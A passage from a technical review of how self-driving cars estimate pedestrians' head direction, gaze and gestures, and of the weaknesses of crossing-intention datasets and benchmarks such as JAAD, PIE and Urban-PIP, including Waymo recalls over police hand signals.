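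*Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a different measure. Its small network sorts images of heads, resized to 50 by 50 pixels, into eight directions 45 degrees apart. It classified 97.35 percent of the images correctly, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring directions. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would have an average error of about 11 degrees if heads were equally likely to point anywhere within each sector.

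The images were probably easier than those from a moving car. They came from four datasets, which included surveillance video from an airport and pictures of people on an outdoor coffee break. The researchers removed images that were too poor to label reliably. They also ran the network on JAAD and PIE, but they show only selected examples and give no error rate. It is therefore unclear how far the error on street footage has fallen since 2015.

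Measurement errors make a head turn less useful for prediction. In the PIE recordings, 73 percent of the pedestrians who crossed had their heads turned to the road four seconds ahead, compared with 37 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.0. If a car's software misclassified one head in five, equally often in both groups, it would detect a turned head in 64 percent of those who cross and 42 percent of those who do not, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. A detected head turn would then raise the probability of crossing from 28 to 37 percent, rather than to 44 percent.

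The speed of a head turn is even harder to measure. If two estimates of head direction half a second apart each have an independent error of 19 degrees, the calculated turning speed is typically wrong by about 50 degrees per second. That is about the difference in turning speed between people who crossed and people who waited in the treadmill experiment. Averaging many frames would help, but less so if a hat or a shadow causes the same error in every frame.

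### Gaze

Head direction is only a substitute for gaze direction. At 30 metres, an iris covers one or two pixels, and a 20-degree turn of the eyes moves the iris about 4 millimetres, or half a pixel. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021) states that most methods for estimating gaze assume the person is close to the camera, for example inside a vehicle. The paper addresses the narrower problem of detecting whether a pedestrian seen from a car is making eye contact.

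Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, used virtual reality to study what information cars lose when they rely on head direction instead of eye gaze. Fifty-one people walked across a virtual shopping street while one or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h, and a headset tracked each person's eyes and head. A small network used two seconds of this data to predict where the person would be two seconds later.

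| Information given to the network | Final error | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking motion and distance to the shuttles | 23.90 cm | – |
| Plus head direction | 23.19 cm | 3.0% lower |
| Plus eye direction | 22.95 cm | 4.0% lower |
| Plus context | 22.66 cm | 5.2% lower |
| Plus eye direction and context | 21.88 cm | 8.5% lower |

Context here meant the angle of approach, the number and spacing of the shuttles, whether they would yield, and whether they displayed a signal. Context reduced the error more than eye direction did. Together, they reduced it by nearly the sum of their separate effects, so they seem to provide different information.

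Head direction thus gave about three quarters of the improvement that eye direction gave. The difference was too small to be conclusive once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. It was largest when a shuttle approached from behind at an angle, so people had to turn to see it. In that case, eye direction lowered the error by 5.4 percent and head direction by 3.1 percent.

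The error also depended on how gaze was labelled. A yes-or-no label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle slightly increased the error, while a label that distinguished between the shuttles, the destination and the surroundings reduced it by 2.6 percent. A continuous measure of gaze direction also records how the gaze is moving, which an eye-contact label would miss.

A car would probably gain less from head direction than this network did, because the headset measured it far more precisely than a roadside image allows. Head direction may also be a poorer substitute for gaze on a real street, since the headset's limited field of view made people move their eyes less than they normally would, as Li, Feng and Krueger point out. However, relying on the head adds little delay. In large sideways shifts of gaze, the eyes lead the head by only 20 to 40 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h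 travels about half a metre at most in that time.

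## Gestures, activities and roles whose meaning depends on the scene

A hand is much easier to see than an iris. With the camera from the earlier example, a hand 10 centimetres wide covers about 18 pixels at 20 metres, and a waving arm covers many more. But even when a car measures a gesture well, it can still fail to infer what the gesture means.

Reading a gesture involves three tasks: *detecting* that an arm moved and how, *classifying* the movement (for example, as a "raised palm"), and *interpreting* what it means in this scene and for whom. Researchers often treat these as one task, but a car can detect and classify a gesture correctly and still do the wrong thing.

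A lean or a head turn is evidence of what a person will do next, whereas a gesture is often a message about what someone else should do. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, call a person's plan for their own actions *self-intention* and their plan for other people's actions *cross-intention*. A forecaster that outputs only paths can't represent cross-intention. It may correctly predict that a police officer will stay in the middle of a junction, but its output won't show that the officer is signalling the car to stop.

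### One raised hand in four scenes

In each of these scenes, someone near the road raises one hand with the palm towards the car.

| Scene | Addressee | Signals in force | What the car is doing | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police officer stopping traffic | Every driver in the lane | A green light, which the officer overrides | Approaching | Stop and wait for the officer's release |
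| Pedestrian giving way | This car | None | Slowing for the pedestrian | Go on slowly, ready to stop |
| Person hailing a taxi | Any free taxi | Green light | Passing, with no booking | Carry on, leaving some room |
| Person greeting a friend | Someone across the road | Green light | Passing | Carry on, but allow for a crossing |

Whether a car has to obey a gesture depends on the person's role. It must obey an officer's raised palm, but the same gesture from a bystander is a request, and no pedestrian's wave entitles a car to run a red light. A gesture's meaning also depends on the car's own movement. If the car has almost stopped, a pedestrian who raises a hand at the kerb probably means "go ahead" or "thank you". If the car is moving fast towards someone already in the road, a raised hand means "stop".

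A gesture meant for someone else can still help an autonomous car predict what a pedestrian will do. A pedestrian who greets a friend on the far pavement, for example, has a reason to cross.

Two people may also give opposite instructions. For the master's thesis *Enhancing Visual-Language Models in Zero-Shot Pedestrian Navigation Gesture Recognition*, Bossen (2025) filmed acted examples, including one in which a supposed police officer and a civilian direct the car in opposite directions. The thesis sketches a ranking with police at the top, then firefighters and medics, then people in reflective vests. But the ranking needs exceptions. A civilian's "stop" might deserve priority over an officer's "go", because the civilian may have seen a child behind the car. Bossen also asks whether an officer could instruct a car to drive into a tree. This part of the project did not get much further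 than collecting the data.

### The same problem with activities

The label "using a phone" fits the woman at the bus stop in the opening example. It also fits someone who holds up a phone to find the car they have booked, and that person may walk towards the car.

Someone pushing a heavy cart can't quickly get back onto the pavement, and may have to use the road where the pavement is narrow. Waymo gives a similar example of a person propelling a wheelchair. It says keypoints help its software learn the pattern of movement and connect it to what the person will do next, instead of only recognising the wheelchair.

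A person loading a van walks back and forth between the van and a building, so a straight-line forecast is wrong each time they turn around. They may also step backwards into the lane with their eyes on a box. Someone leaving a bus may walk off along the pavement or cross in front of the bus, which hides them from passing cars. A ball rolling into a residential street is a warning that a child may follow, and that child will be watching the ball. A moving ball beside a fenced sports pitch is a much weaker warning.

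### Why a list of classes runs out

Developers would struggle to list every case because each added factor multiplies the number of cases. Twenty activities, ten kinds of place and five possible addressees make 1,000 combinations, and a test fleet would seldom record most of them.

Explicit gestures are rare. Bossen and colleagues cite a study that found explicit communication from pedestrians in 2.7 percent of road crossings. At that rate, 10,000 recorded crossings would contain 270 examples. If one in a hundred of these was a warning about a hidden danger, developers would have about three warnings to split between training and testing.

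Bossen's thesis describes a bus driver who puts out a hand to warn a cyclist about a pedestrian the cyclist can't see. The cyclist stops. The pedestrian waves the cyclist on, but the cyclist nods for the pedestrian to go first. The bus driver's gesture doesn't look like a standard stop signal, so a classifier trained on standard signals would probably miss it. Gestures also vary between countries, which adds classes and leaves fewer examples of each.

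Rare gestures can still matter a great deal. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites a study in Qatar in which drivers yielded 2.8 times as often when pedestrians gestured to them. It also notes that gestures become necessary in deadlocks, when the formal rules don't settle who goes first.

Bossen's alternative to a longer list is a general vision-language model. Such a model might describe an unfamiliar movement in words, draw on its knowledge of traffic and social customs, and then interpret the movement. Tests so far have found problems at all three stages.

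### Gestures that the model doesn't detect

Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, investigated why a general model misreads gestures. Only 23 of the 346 JAAD videos contained an explicit gesture towards the car. The researchers used these, along with 23 in which pedestrians only looked at the car and 23 in which they did neither. OpenAI's GPT-4o received still frames from each video and rated the evidence of a gesture as 0, 0.5 or 1. They repeated this with three differently worded prompts and took the majority answer.

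GPT-4o was wrong or undecided on 21 of the 23 videos with gestures. It was also wrong or undecided on 26 of the other 46 videos, but it was undecided on most of those 26.

A researcher reviewed the 21 videos and found that 16 of the gestures were subtle and quick. People often raised a hand only to the waist or chest, where it blended in with their clothes. Some were carrying bags, so a wave looked like someone adjusting a strap. The dataset's labels recorded one nod that the researcher couldn't find even after several viewings. The other five gestures, such as a hand above the shoulder, were somewhat plainer, but GPT-4o still failed to recognise them with confidence.

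Context sometimes misled the model. In its explanations, it took a marked crossing to mean that nobody would need to gesture, which could lead it to overlook a small wave of thanks. In other videos it reported no hand movement but still answered "ambiguous" because someone was near the car or looking at it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that such models can give reasons that don't match the images, so these explanations are weak evidence of how GPT-4o reached its answers.

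### Sorting clear gestures into classes

Mahdi and colleagues tested a specialised classifier on much clearer footage. WIVW, a German traffic research institute, had recorded over 1,000 videos of people making gestures outdoors and in virtual reality. The researchers selected 180 outdoor videos filmed from the front and sorted them into the classes "stop" (53 videos), "go" (28), "thank and greet" (48) and "no gesture" (51).

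Their software estimates 17 keypoints in every frame. It measures each position from the middle of the hips and divides by the size of the torso, so people at different distances give similar numbers. It then reduces each video to 76 features:

- the average and maximum horizontal and vertical position of every keypoint (68 features)
- the average distance from each hand to its shoulder, and between the hands (3 features)
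- the average speed and acceleration of each hand, and the ratio of the two speeds (5 features)

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then chooses the class. It was right 83 percent of the time using only positions and distances, 67 percent using only movement, and 87 percent using both.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the videos between training and testing, or whether the same people appear in both. If they do, the classifier may have learned how particular volunteers stand and wave, and it would probably do worse with strangers.

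The test set was also small. The published percentages are consistent with 54 videos, of which the full classifier classified 47 correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 94 percent.

"Stop" was the hardest gesture to classify, and the most dangerous for a car to miss. Adding movement raised the share of "stop" gestures that the classifier recognised from 59 to 71 percent, which seems to be a difference of two videos out of 17. Mahdi and colleagues think the remaining errors arose because some "stop" gestures involve repeated movements, as do waving a car on and greeting someone. A car that mistook "stop" for either of these might keep going.

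Gestures would be harder to classify in real traffic. The researchers left out ambiguous gestures, such as "don't understand", as well as "stop" gestures that didn't fit their definitions, such as waving an arm from side to side. They used videos cropped to one person and trimmed to the gesture, whereas a car would have to find the right person and work out when the gesture began. The most useful feature was the speed of the left hand, which Mahdi and colleagues attribute to people on the right side of the road gesturing mainly with that hand. It might be less useful for people on the left. Cropping also removed the street, so the classifier could not determine whom a gesture was for.

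### General models without gesture training

Bossen and colleagues tested three vision-language models that had no special training on traffic gestures. They created two datasets. *Acted Traffic Gestures* contains eight videos, each one to four seconds long, of a single actor standing in front of a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. *Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild* contains 18 videos filmed from a Tesla while police directed traffic around a bicycle race. They tested the models only on the acted videos and released the street videos without labels.

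They compared the models with licensed drivers who wrote captions for the same videos. In the first test, software measured how closely each caption matched a reference caption in meaning. The second test was to assign each eight-frame segment to one of nine classes, such as "stop", "reverse" or "hail". F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

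| | Caption similarity | Classification accuracy | Classification F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers' captions | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Caption similarity differed little between the models and the drivers, so it is probably a poor measure of who understood the gesture. The classification scores are more informative. Qwen2 labeled 56 of the 62 segments "stop", and VideoLLaMA2 labeled 53 of them "hail".

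In the third test, a person listened to a caption and acted out the movement, and software compared the result with the original. The reference caption produced an average error of about 300, compared with about 400 for the two VideoLLaMA models and 600 for Qwen2. The researchers report this for only one video, and the person who acted it out differed in height from the original actor.

Bossen and colleagues concluded that none of the models was accurate and robust enough to trust. That is fair for these models, which performed poorly even with one person against a white wall. But eight frames last only about a quarter of a second, and even the drivers' captions gave an F1 of just 0.70. The researchers also considered only models that could run offline, which excluded stronger ones. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) repeats the conclusion, but it draws on the same datasets,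 so it is not separate confirmation.

Bossen's thesis then tested drawing a skeleton over the video and giving the model an extra description of the body. VideoLLaMA3's F1 was between 0.02 and 0.06 with or without these additions.

### Knowing the gesture but not the response

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) separated interpreting a gesture from classifying it. It combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenes, including a lane with moving traffic, a crosswalk with a waiting car, a hospital ward and a living room. A model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay closer attention, get help, do nothing, or check with a human. The correct response to the same photograph could therefore change with the scene.

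GPT-4o named 98.4 percent of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3 percent of the time. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common answer for the scene would have scored 58.3 percent. Even when the researchers stated in words which gesture the person was making, no model scored above 56.2 percent, so better gesture recognition would have helped very little.

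GPT-4o looks better on a measure that weights the five responses equally, scoring 52.6 out of 100 compared with 37.3 for the rule, so it was using some information from the combination of gesture and scene. Its mistakes were mostly dangerous ones. In 20.4 percent of all cases it recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when it should have, while it intervened needlessly in only 2.9 percent. The four smaller models in the test almost never chose to check with a human, though this was the right answer a quarter of the time.

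The correct answers are debatable, because the written scenes deliberately omit the person's role. Someone with a raised palm in a traffic lane could be an officer or a stranded driver, and the best response might depend on which. A small panel decided the answers for just 48 combinations of gesture and scene. The models also saw still photographs, which can't show whether a hand is waving.

The version of GPT-4o in this test dates from August 2024. None of these gesture tests includes a model released in 2026, so they don't show how well the latest models would do.

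### Officers and road workers

Waymo says it has been working on hand signals for a decade. It began teaching its cars to recognise cyclists' signals in 2016, according to Glon's *Waymo’s self-driving prototype obeys a traffic cop’s hand signals*. Glon describes a later company video in which a car stops at a junction in Tempe where the traffic lights are out, then follows a police officer's signals. In 2022 Waymo wrote that its cars could detect the hand signals of cyclists and traffic controllers from raw camera or lidar data, and that keypoints made detection earlier and more accurate. Waymo gave no success rate, and companies naturally choose videos that went well.

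According to an early 2025 Futurism article, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's programme for dealing with emergency services met industry standards, including the ability to respond to traffic officers' hand signals. The same article described a Waymo that froze in front of a construction worker who was waving it on while holding a stop sign. The cause is unclear, but the sign and the wave conflicted. A human driver would probably have followed the wave, since the worker controlled the sign and had evidently decided to let the car through.

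A more serious problem emerged in November 2026, when Waymo filed two recalls. They concerned closed freeway lanes and "intersections with manual traffic control", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The second recall covered 4,488 cars with software from before 17 September, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026), a Chinese report on the official notice. These cars could stop for an officer's hand signals and then enter the junction without permission. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a software update had fixed one of the two problems before Waymo filed. This was evidently the hand-signal problem, because Waymo was still working on the closed lanes.

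The cars had responded correctly to the first signal, so the failure came after the stage that the gesture tests measure. One possible explanation is that officers often stop one lane, then lower their arm and turn to wave another lane through. The camera then records either no gesture or a wave meant for someone else, but the order to stop still applies. Software that classifies each moment separately would not retain that order. The software has to store the order and who gave it until that officer or a colleague releases the car.

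Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again before the signal ended.

Some orders involve no hand signal. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes an incident on 6 November 2026, when California Highway Patrol cars were holding back freeway traffic so that officers could clear debris. A Waymo looked for a way around them until the officers closed the gap. In a related manoeuvre, a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused the first time, but staying behind because a police car with its lights on was plainly not inviting anyone to pass. If an ordinary car drove that way, other drivers would assume that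 something was wrong with its driver.

These reports can't establish a failure rate, because a robotaxi that obeys an officer seldom makes the news, but they show that the problem persists in a large commercial fleet. Hogan adds that the car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, or that this person may not be a police officer.

When the software can't interpret a scene confidently, the car can send a request for help to a person. In a blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, Waymo wrote that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check. A check is sensible when a gesture is ambiguous, but it takes time. Stanford CIS warns that if there aren't enough remote staff, and the cars block one another while they wait, the delays can keep growing.

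## Labels and test data for crossing intention

Researchers need a correct label for every pedestrian in the video to train or test a model that predicts crossings. Annotators can usually agree on how to label a raised palm by watching the video. Intention to cross is harder to label because the filming car drives on and nobody asks the pedestrian, who may not have decided yet.

Researchers therefore use one of two substitutes. An *action label* records whether the person went on to cross in front of the car, which an annotator checks by watching the rest of the recording. An *observer label* records whether people who watch a short clip think the pedestrian wanted to cross.

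Suppose a woman wants to reach a pharmacy across the road. At the kerb, she sees a car coming at 40 km/h, waits for it to pass, and then crosses. Her action label is "not crossing", the same as for someone waiting for a bus. Observers would probably judge that she wanted to cross, so her observer label would match that of someone who steps out in front of the car. The action label also depends on the driver. If the car had slowed down, she might have gone first, and the same posture and glance would have been labelled "crossing".

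PIE, the video collection from Toronto, has both kinds of label. Its observer label is the average of the viewers' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Rasouli and Kotseruba describe it as an estimate of intention, not ground truth. They divided the scale into three equal parts, which put 1,285 pedestrians in the group that wanted to cross, 329 in the group that did not, and 220 in an uncertain group in between. In the test data, 78 percent of the clips in the uncertain group showed people who were mostly standing still.

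Observer labels are hard for models to reproduce. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four models on both action labels and observer labels and calculated balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. On action labels, the best model reached 0.85, where guessing scores 0.50. On observer labels, which have three classes, the best reached 0.45, where guessing scores 0.33. The highest plain accuracy on observer labels was 0.76, but always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 0.75. Disagreement among the observers probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

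### JAAD, PIE and Frontal Urban-PIP

Most research on crossing prediction uses PIE and an older dataset, JAAD. JAAD has two versions. JAAD-beh contains only the pedestrians whose behaviour annotators labelled in detail, most of whom crossed. JAAD-all adds about 2,100 bystanders.

*PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third collection, Urban-PIP, with labels for 1,481 pedestrians in video from Waymo's cars. Its frontal subset contains the 184 pedestrians who appeared only in the front camera, so researchers can use it to test models built for a single camera.

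| | JAAD | PIE | Frontal Urban-PIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds from North America and Europe | Over six hours in central Toronto | 16-second clips from three places |
| Weather | Sun, rain and snow | Clear | Varied |
| Share who crossed | 62% (JAAD-beh), 19% (JAAD-all) | 28% | 30% |
| Filming car's speed | Words such as "moving slow" or "decelerating" | Measured | Measured |

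JAAD and PIE also have bounding boxes around the pedestrians and labels for walking, looking, gestures, traffic lights and crosswalks. JAAD has intention labels too, but Rasouli and Kotseruba chose not to use them because of how they were assigned. The annotators had labeled pedestrians as not intending to cross if they did not interact with the car or seemed irrelevant, and everyone else as intending to cross.

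In the usual test, a model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts, yes or no, whether the pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. Vinkestijn and You found that only 14 of 40 papers on crossing prediction tested any model more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds.

Researchers choose these clips with hindsight, counting back from the moment when the person starts to cross or, if the person doesn't cross, from the last frame in which they are visible. A car on the road has no such reference point and has to keep forecasting for everyone in view. Clips of people who didn't cross also often end just before the car passes them, so a model could identify these people from the size and position of their bounding boxes, regardless of what they were doing.

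### How much small test sets can show

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, compared models on 126 test samples from JAAD, 719 from PIE and 94 from Frontal Urban-PIP. The best conventional model on the smallest set was PIP-Net, with an accuracy of 0.73. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent samples is:

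*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.73 × 0.27 / 94) ≈ 0.046*

The 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error, or 9 percentage points, so PIP-Net's true accuracy on such data could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.82. A program that always answered "no" would score 0.70 on the whole frontal subset, which is well within this range.

PIP-Net's results match those in the 2024 paper, which may have used all 184 pedestrians. If it did, the range would be 0.67 to 0.79, which still includes 0.70.

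The same formula gives a margin of 2 points for an accuracy of 0.91 on PIE, and 8 points for an accuracy of 0.74 on 126 samples from JAAD. But 126 may be the number of test videos, not pedestrians. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) lists 188, 32 and 126 pedestrians for training, validation and testing. These add up to 346, the number of videos in JAAD, but the paper gives a total of 686 pedestrians. If so, the test set would contain roughly 250 labelled pedestrians, and the margin would be about 5 points.

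Published tests often contain many more clips than pedestrians, which makes them seem more precise than they are. *Learning Trajectory-Conditioned Relations to Predict Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2023) follows the common practice of taking several overlapping clips from each person's track. With an 80 percent overlap, each clip starts a tenth of a second after the last, so one person can supply about 11 clips between one and two seconds before the event. These clips are nearly identical and have the same correct answer, so they add little independent evidence.

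These margins are at least as large as most recent gains on JAAD-beh. The table compares accuracy for three recent models and one older one. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) describes MFT. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of that name and lists the older PedCMT for comparison. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT. The first row gives the approximate score for always choosing the more common answer.

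| | JAAD-beh | JAAD-all | PIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the commoner answer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| PedCMT (2024) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| MFT (2025) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ESIA (2026) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

PedCMT uses only the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed, yet it has the highest score in the PIE column. ESIA and ADAPT also use images, and ADAPT adds skeletons. High accuracy on PIE is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret posture or gaze. MFT's scores are probably higher than it could achieve in a car, because Li and colleagues gave it human annotators' labels for gaze, gestures and surroundings, whereas a car would have to estimate these from sensor data.

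### Scores on unfamiliar data

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang's comparison also shows how scores fall when a model trained on one dataset is tested on another. None of the models below was trained on Frontal Urban-PIP.

| Model | PIE | Frontal Urban-PIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCPA | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| CAPformer | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| GraphPlus | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIP-Net | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Always "no" (approximate) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

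Three of the four models did worse on the new data than a program that ignores the video. Azarmi and colleagues (2024) say this happened because the software that supplied these models with body poses and a labelled map of the scene worked poorly on the new video. PIP-Net did better, but its developers also created the dataset, so this was not an independent test. At least one of the published figures is wrong or uses a different definition. PCPA's F1 on the new data is 0.58, higher than both its precision (0.51) and its recall (0.47), which is impossible if all three describe the same class.

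Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a broader test, *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*. They trained eleven models on PIE, JAAD-beh and JAAD-all in turn and tested each version on all three. Every model did worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to how often people crossed. Models trained on JAAD-all did well on JAAD-beh, but only because JAAD-all includes JAAD-beh.

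Even when the researchers averaged the predictions of each model's three versions, no model had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.63 on JAAD-beh. General video-recognition networks did about as well as models designed for pedestrians. The datasets differ in how large pedestrians appear, where they stand in the picture, the lighting and how many of them cross, and it isn't possible to tell from the study which difference mattered most.

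Those models are now old, but the problem persists at longer prediction horizons. In 2026 Vinkestijn and You trained several models on PIE and tested them on JAAD without further training. When predicting four seconds ahead, most did worse than chance, and the best earlier model had an AUC of 0.56. Their own system, which adapts a vision-language model, reached 0.63.

One possible remedy is to train on more varied data. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) compares models trained on PIE and JAAD together. However, its test clips come from the same two datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would perform on a third.

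### The speed of the filming car

The PIE video was recorded from a car whose human driver was also watching the pedestrians. If the driver braked on seeing someone about to step out, the data includes the drop in speed. A model can learn to predict a crossing from that drop, copying the driver's judgement without learning to interpret the pedestrian's behaviour.

Rasouli and Kotseruba's counts show how well the car's speed alone predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. Their PIE test clips end one to three seconds before the event.

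| Average speed of the filming car | Crossing clips | Other clips | Share crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 792 | 210 | 79% |
| Up to 5 km/h | 170 | 189 | 47% |
| 5–10 km/h | 102 | 262 | 28% |
| 10–20 km/h | 87 | 748 | 10% |
| 20–30 km/h | 79 | 1,127 | 7% |
| Over 30 km/h | 25 | 667 | 4% |

Based on these counts, a rule that uses no information about the pedestrian and predicts a crossing whenever the car is stationary would be right 85 percent of the time. The four trained models scored between 83 and 89 percent, so the rule would beat the weakest of them.

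Yielding drivers account for only some of this, since many of the stationary cars must have been waiting at red lights, when pedestrians often have a signal to cross. In either case, a forecast is of little use once the car has stopped. Only 104 of the 1,255 crossing clips, or 8 percent, show a car travelling faster than 20 km/h, when an early warning would matter most. A model could misclassify all 104 and lower its overall accuracy by little more than two percentage points.

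The best model's average precision fell from 0.95 with a stationary car to 0.16 above 30 km/h. Rasouli and Kotseruba suggest that the car's movement makes pedestrians' movements harder to interpret and that pedestrians are less sure what to do around a moving car. Much of the fall, though, happens because crossings are rarer at higher speeds. Random guessing would score about 0.79 for stationary cars and 0.04 above 30 km/h, so the model was still much better than guessing above 30 km/h, but most of its predictions that someone will cross would be wrong at that speed.

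Li and colleagues measured the effect of speed directly by removing inputs from MFT and retraining it on PIE.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian's box | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Box and car's speed | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Box, pedestrian's behaviour and surroundings | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| All of these | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Adding the car's speed to the box improved accuracy as much as adding all the labels for gaze, gestures, traffic lights and crosswalks, and it improved the AUC more. Adding those labels to the box and speed raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.90. On JAAD-beh, which describes the car's motion only in words, removing that description lowered accuracy by 4 points.

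The effect was smaller in PIP-Net, which lost 3.8 percent of its accuracy without the car's speed and 3.5 percent without body poses. Azarmi and colleagues cite a warning from the CAPformer research that a model given the car's speed tends to learn from the car slowing down instead of from the pedestrian.

Removing the car's speed from the input doesn't fully remove the shortcut. The box around someone standing at the kerb grows and drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car moves forward, but stays where it is when the car is stationary. A model that receives only boxes can still infer roughly how the car is moving.

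Speed can also be a legitimate cue, because pedestrians may decide to cross when they see a car slowing. These experiments can't separate that effect from the driver's reaction to the pedestrian. The difference matters for a self-driving car because its speed depends on its own forecasts. If its model has learned that people rarely step out in front of a car that isn't slowing, it may forecast no crossing, and the car may not slow as a result. A fairer test would use only clips that end before the human driver starts to brake. Researchers could also change the recorded speed without changing the video and measure how much the forecast changes.

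### When observers recognise an intention

A single observer label for a whole clip can't show when the intention became apparent. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead records how people's judgements change as a scene unfolds. Its observers judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the filming car, whereas PIE's observers judged whether the person wanted to cross at all. In the pharmacy example, PSI's observers might change their answer from "crossing" to "not crossing" once the woman stopped to let the car pass.

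*When Do They Cross?* (2025) used PSI to measure the delay between perceived intention and action. For every frame, the researchers averaged the judgements of 24 observers, counting "crossing" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "not crossing" as 0. They treated an intention to cross as clear once the average passed 0.67. In 111 cases, they compared that moment with the time of the pedestrian's action.

For pedestrians who walked steadily into the road, observers recognised the intention to cross an average of 1.0 seconds before the crossing began (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.0 seconds). For those who sped up and crossed, observers recognised it an average of 1.0 seconds before they sped up (0.2 to 1.8 seconds). In the other three groups, which included people who slowed down and didn't cross, observers on average recognised the intention only after the pedestrian's movement had changed. The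 intervals in those groups were wide and included zero, and the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant overall.

A second of extra warning is useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, but a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop. Even a model that perfectly reproduced these observers' judgements would therefore often be too late for gentle braking. The exact delay also depends on the 0.67 threshold, because a lower one would count intentions as clear earlier but produce more false alarms.

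### What a more useful test would measure

The usual test fixes the same warning time for every model and then measures accuracy. For driving, a more useful test would fix the false-alarm rate and measure how much warning each model gives.

Accuracy on PIE is a poor guide to the number of false alarms on an ordinary street, because a large share of PIE's pedestrians cross. ADAPT detects 81 percent of the crossings on PIE, and its precision implies that it wrongly flags about 6 percent of the clips without a crossing. If 20 out of 1,000 pedestrians on a street crossed in front of the car and these rates stayed the same, ADAPT would correctly flag 16 people and wrongly flag 59, or nearly four false alarms for each correct detection.

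To measure warning time, researchers would run the model continuously on long recordings that include everyone near the road. They would adjust its alarm threshold until it raised, for instance, one false alarm per hour of driving. For every crossing, they would record how long before the pedestrian's first step the alarm came on and stayed on, counting a missed crossing as no warning.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A gives three seconds of warning for 40 percent of crossings and none for the rest, while model B gives one second for 90 percent. B would score far higher in a test of predictions made one second before the crossing. A would still prevent more collisions in situations like the earlier example, where a car approaching a kerb at 30 mph could stop gently with three seconds of warning but could not stop with one second, even by braking hard. B might do better where cars drive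 slowly.

The forecast horizon matters because, in existing results, models score lower when they predict further ahead. MFT's accuracy on PIE fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when Li and colleagues had it predict two to three seconds ahead instead of one to two. Vinkestijn and You cite another model, CIPF, whose F1 fell from 0.84 at one second to 0.61 at four.

An alarm also has to be steady, because a car that repeatedly brakes and releases would be unpleasant to ride in and confusing to others. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested this by counting a pedestrian as correctly predicted only if the model was right on every clip of that person. On PIE, the best model's accuracy was 0.91 when averaged over each person's clips but 0.80 under this stricter rule, and PCPA's fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

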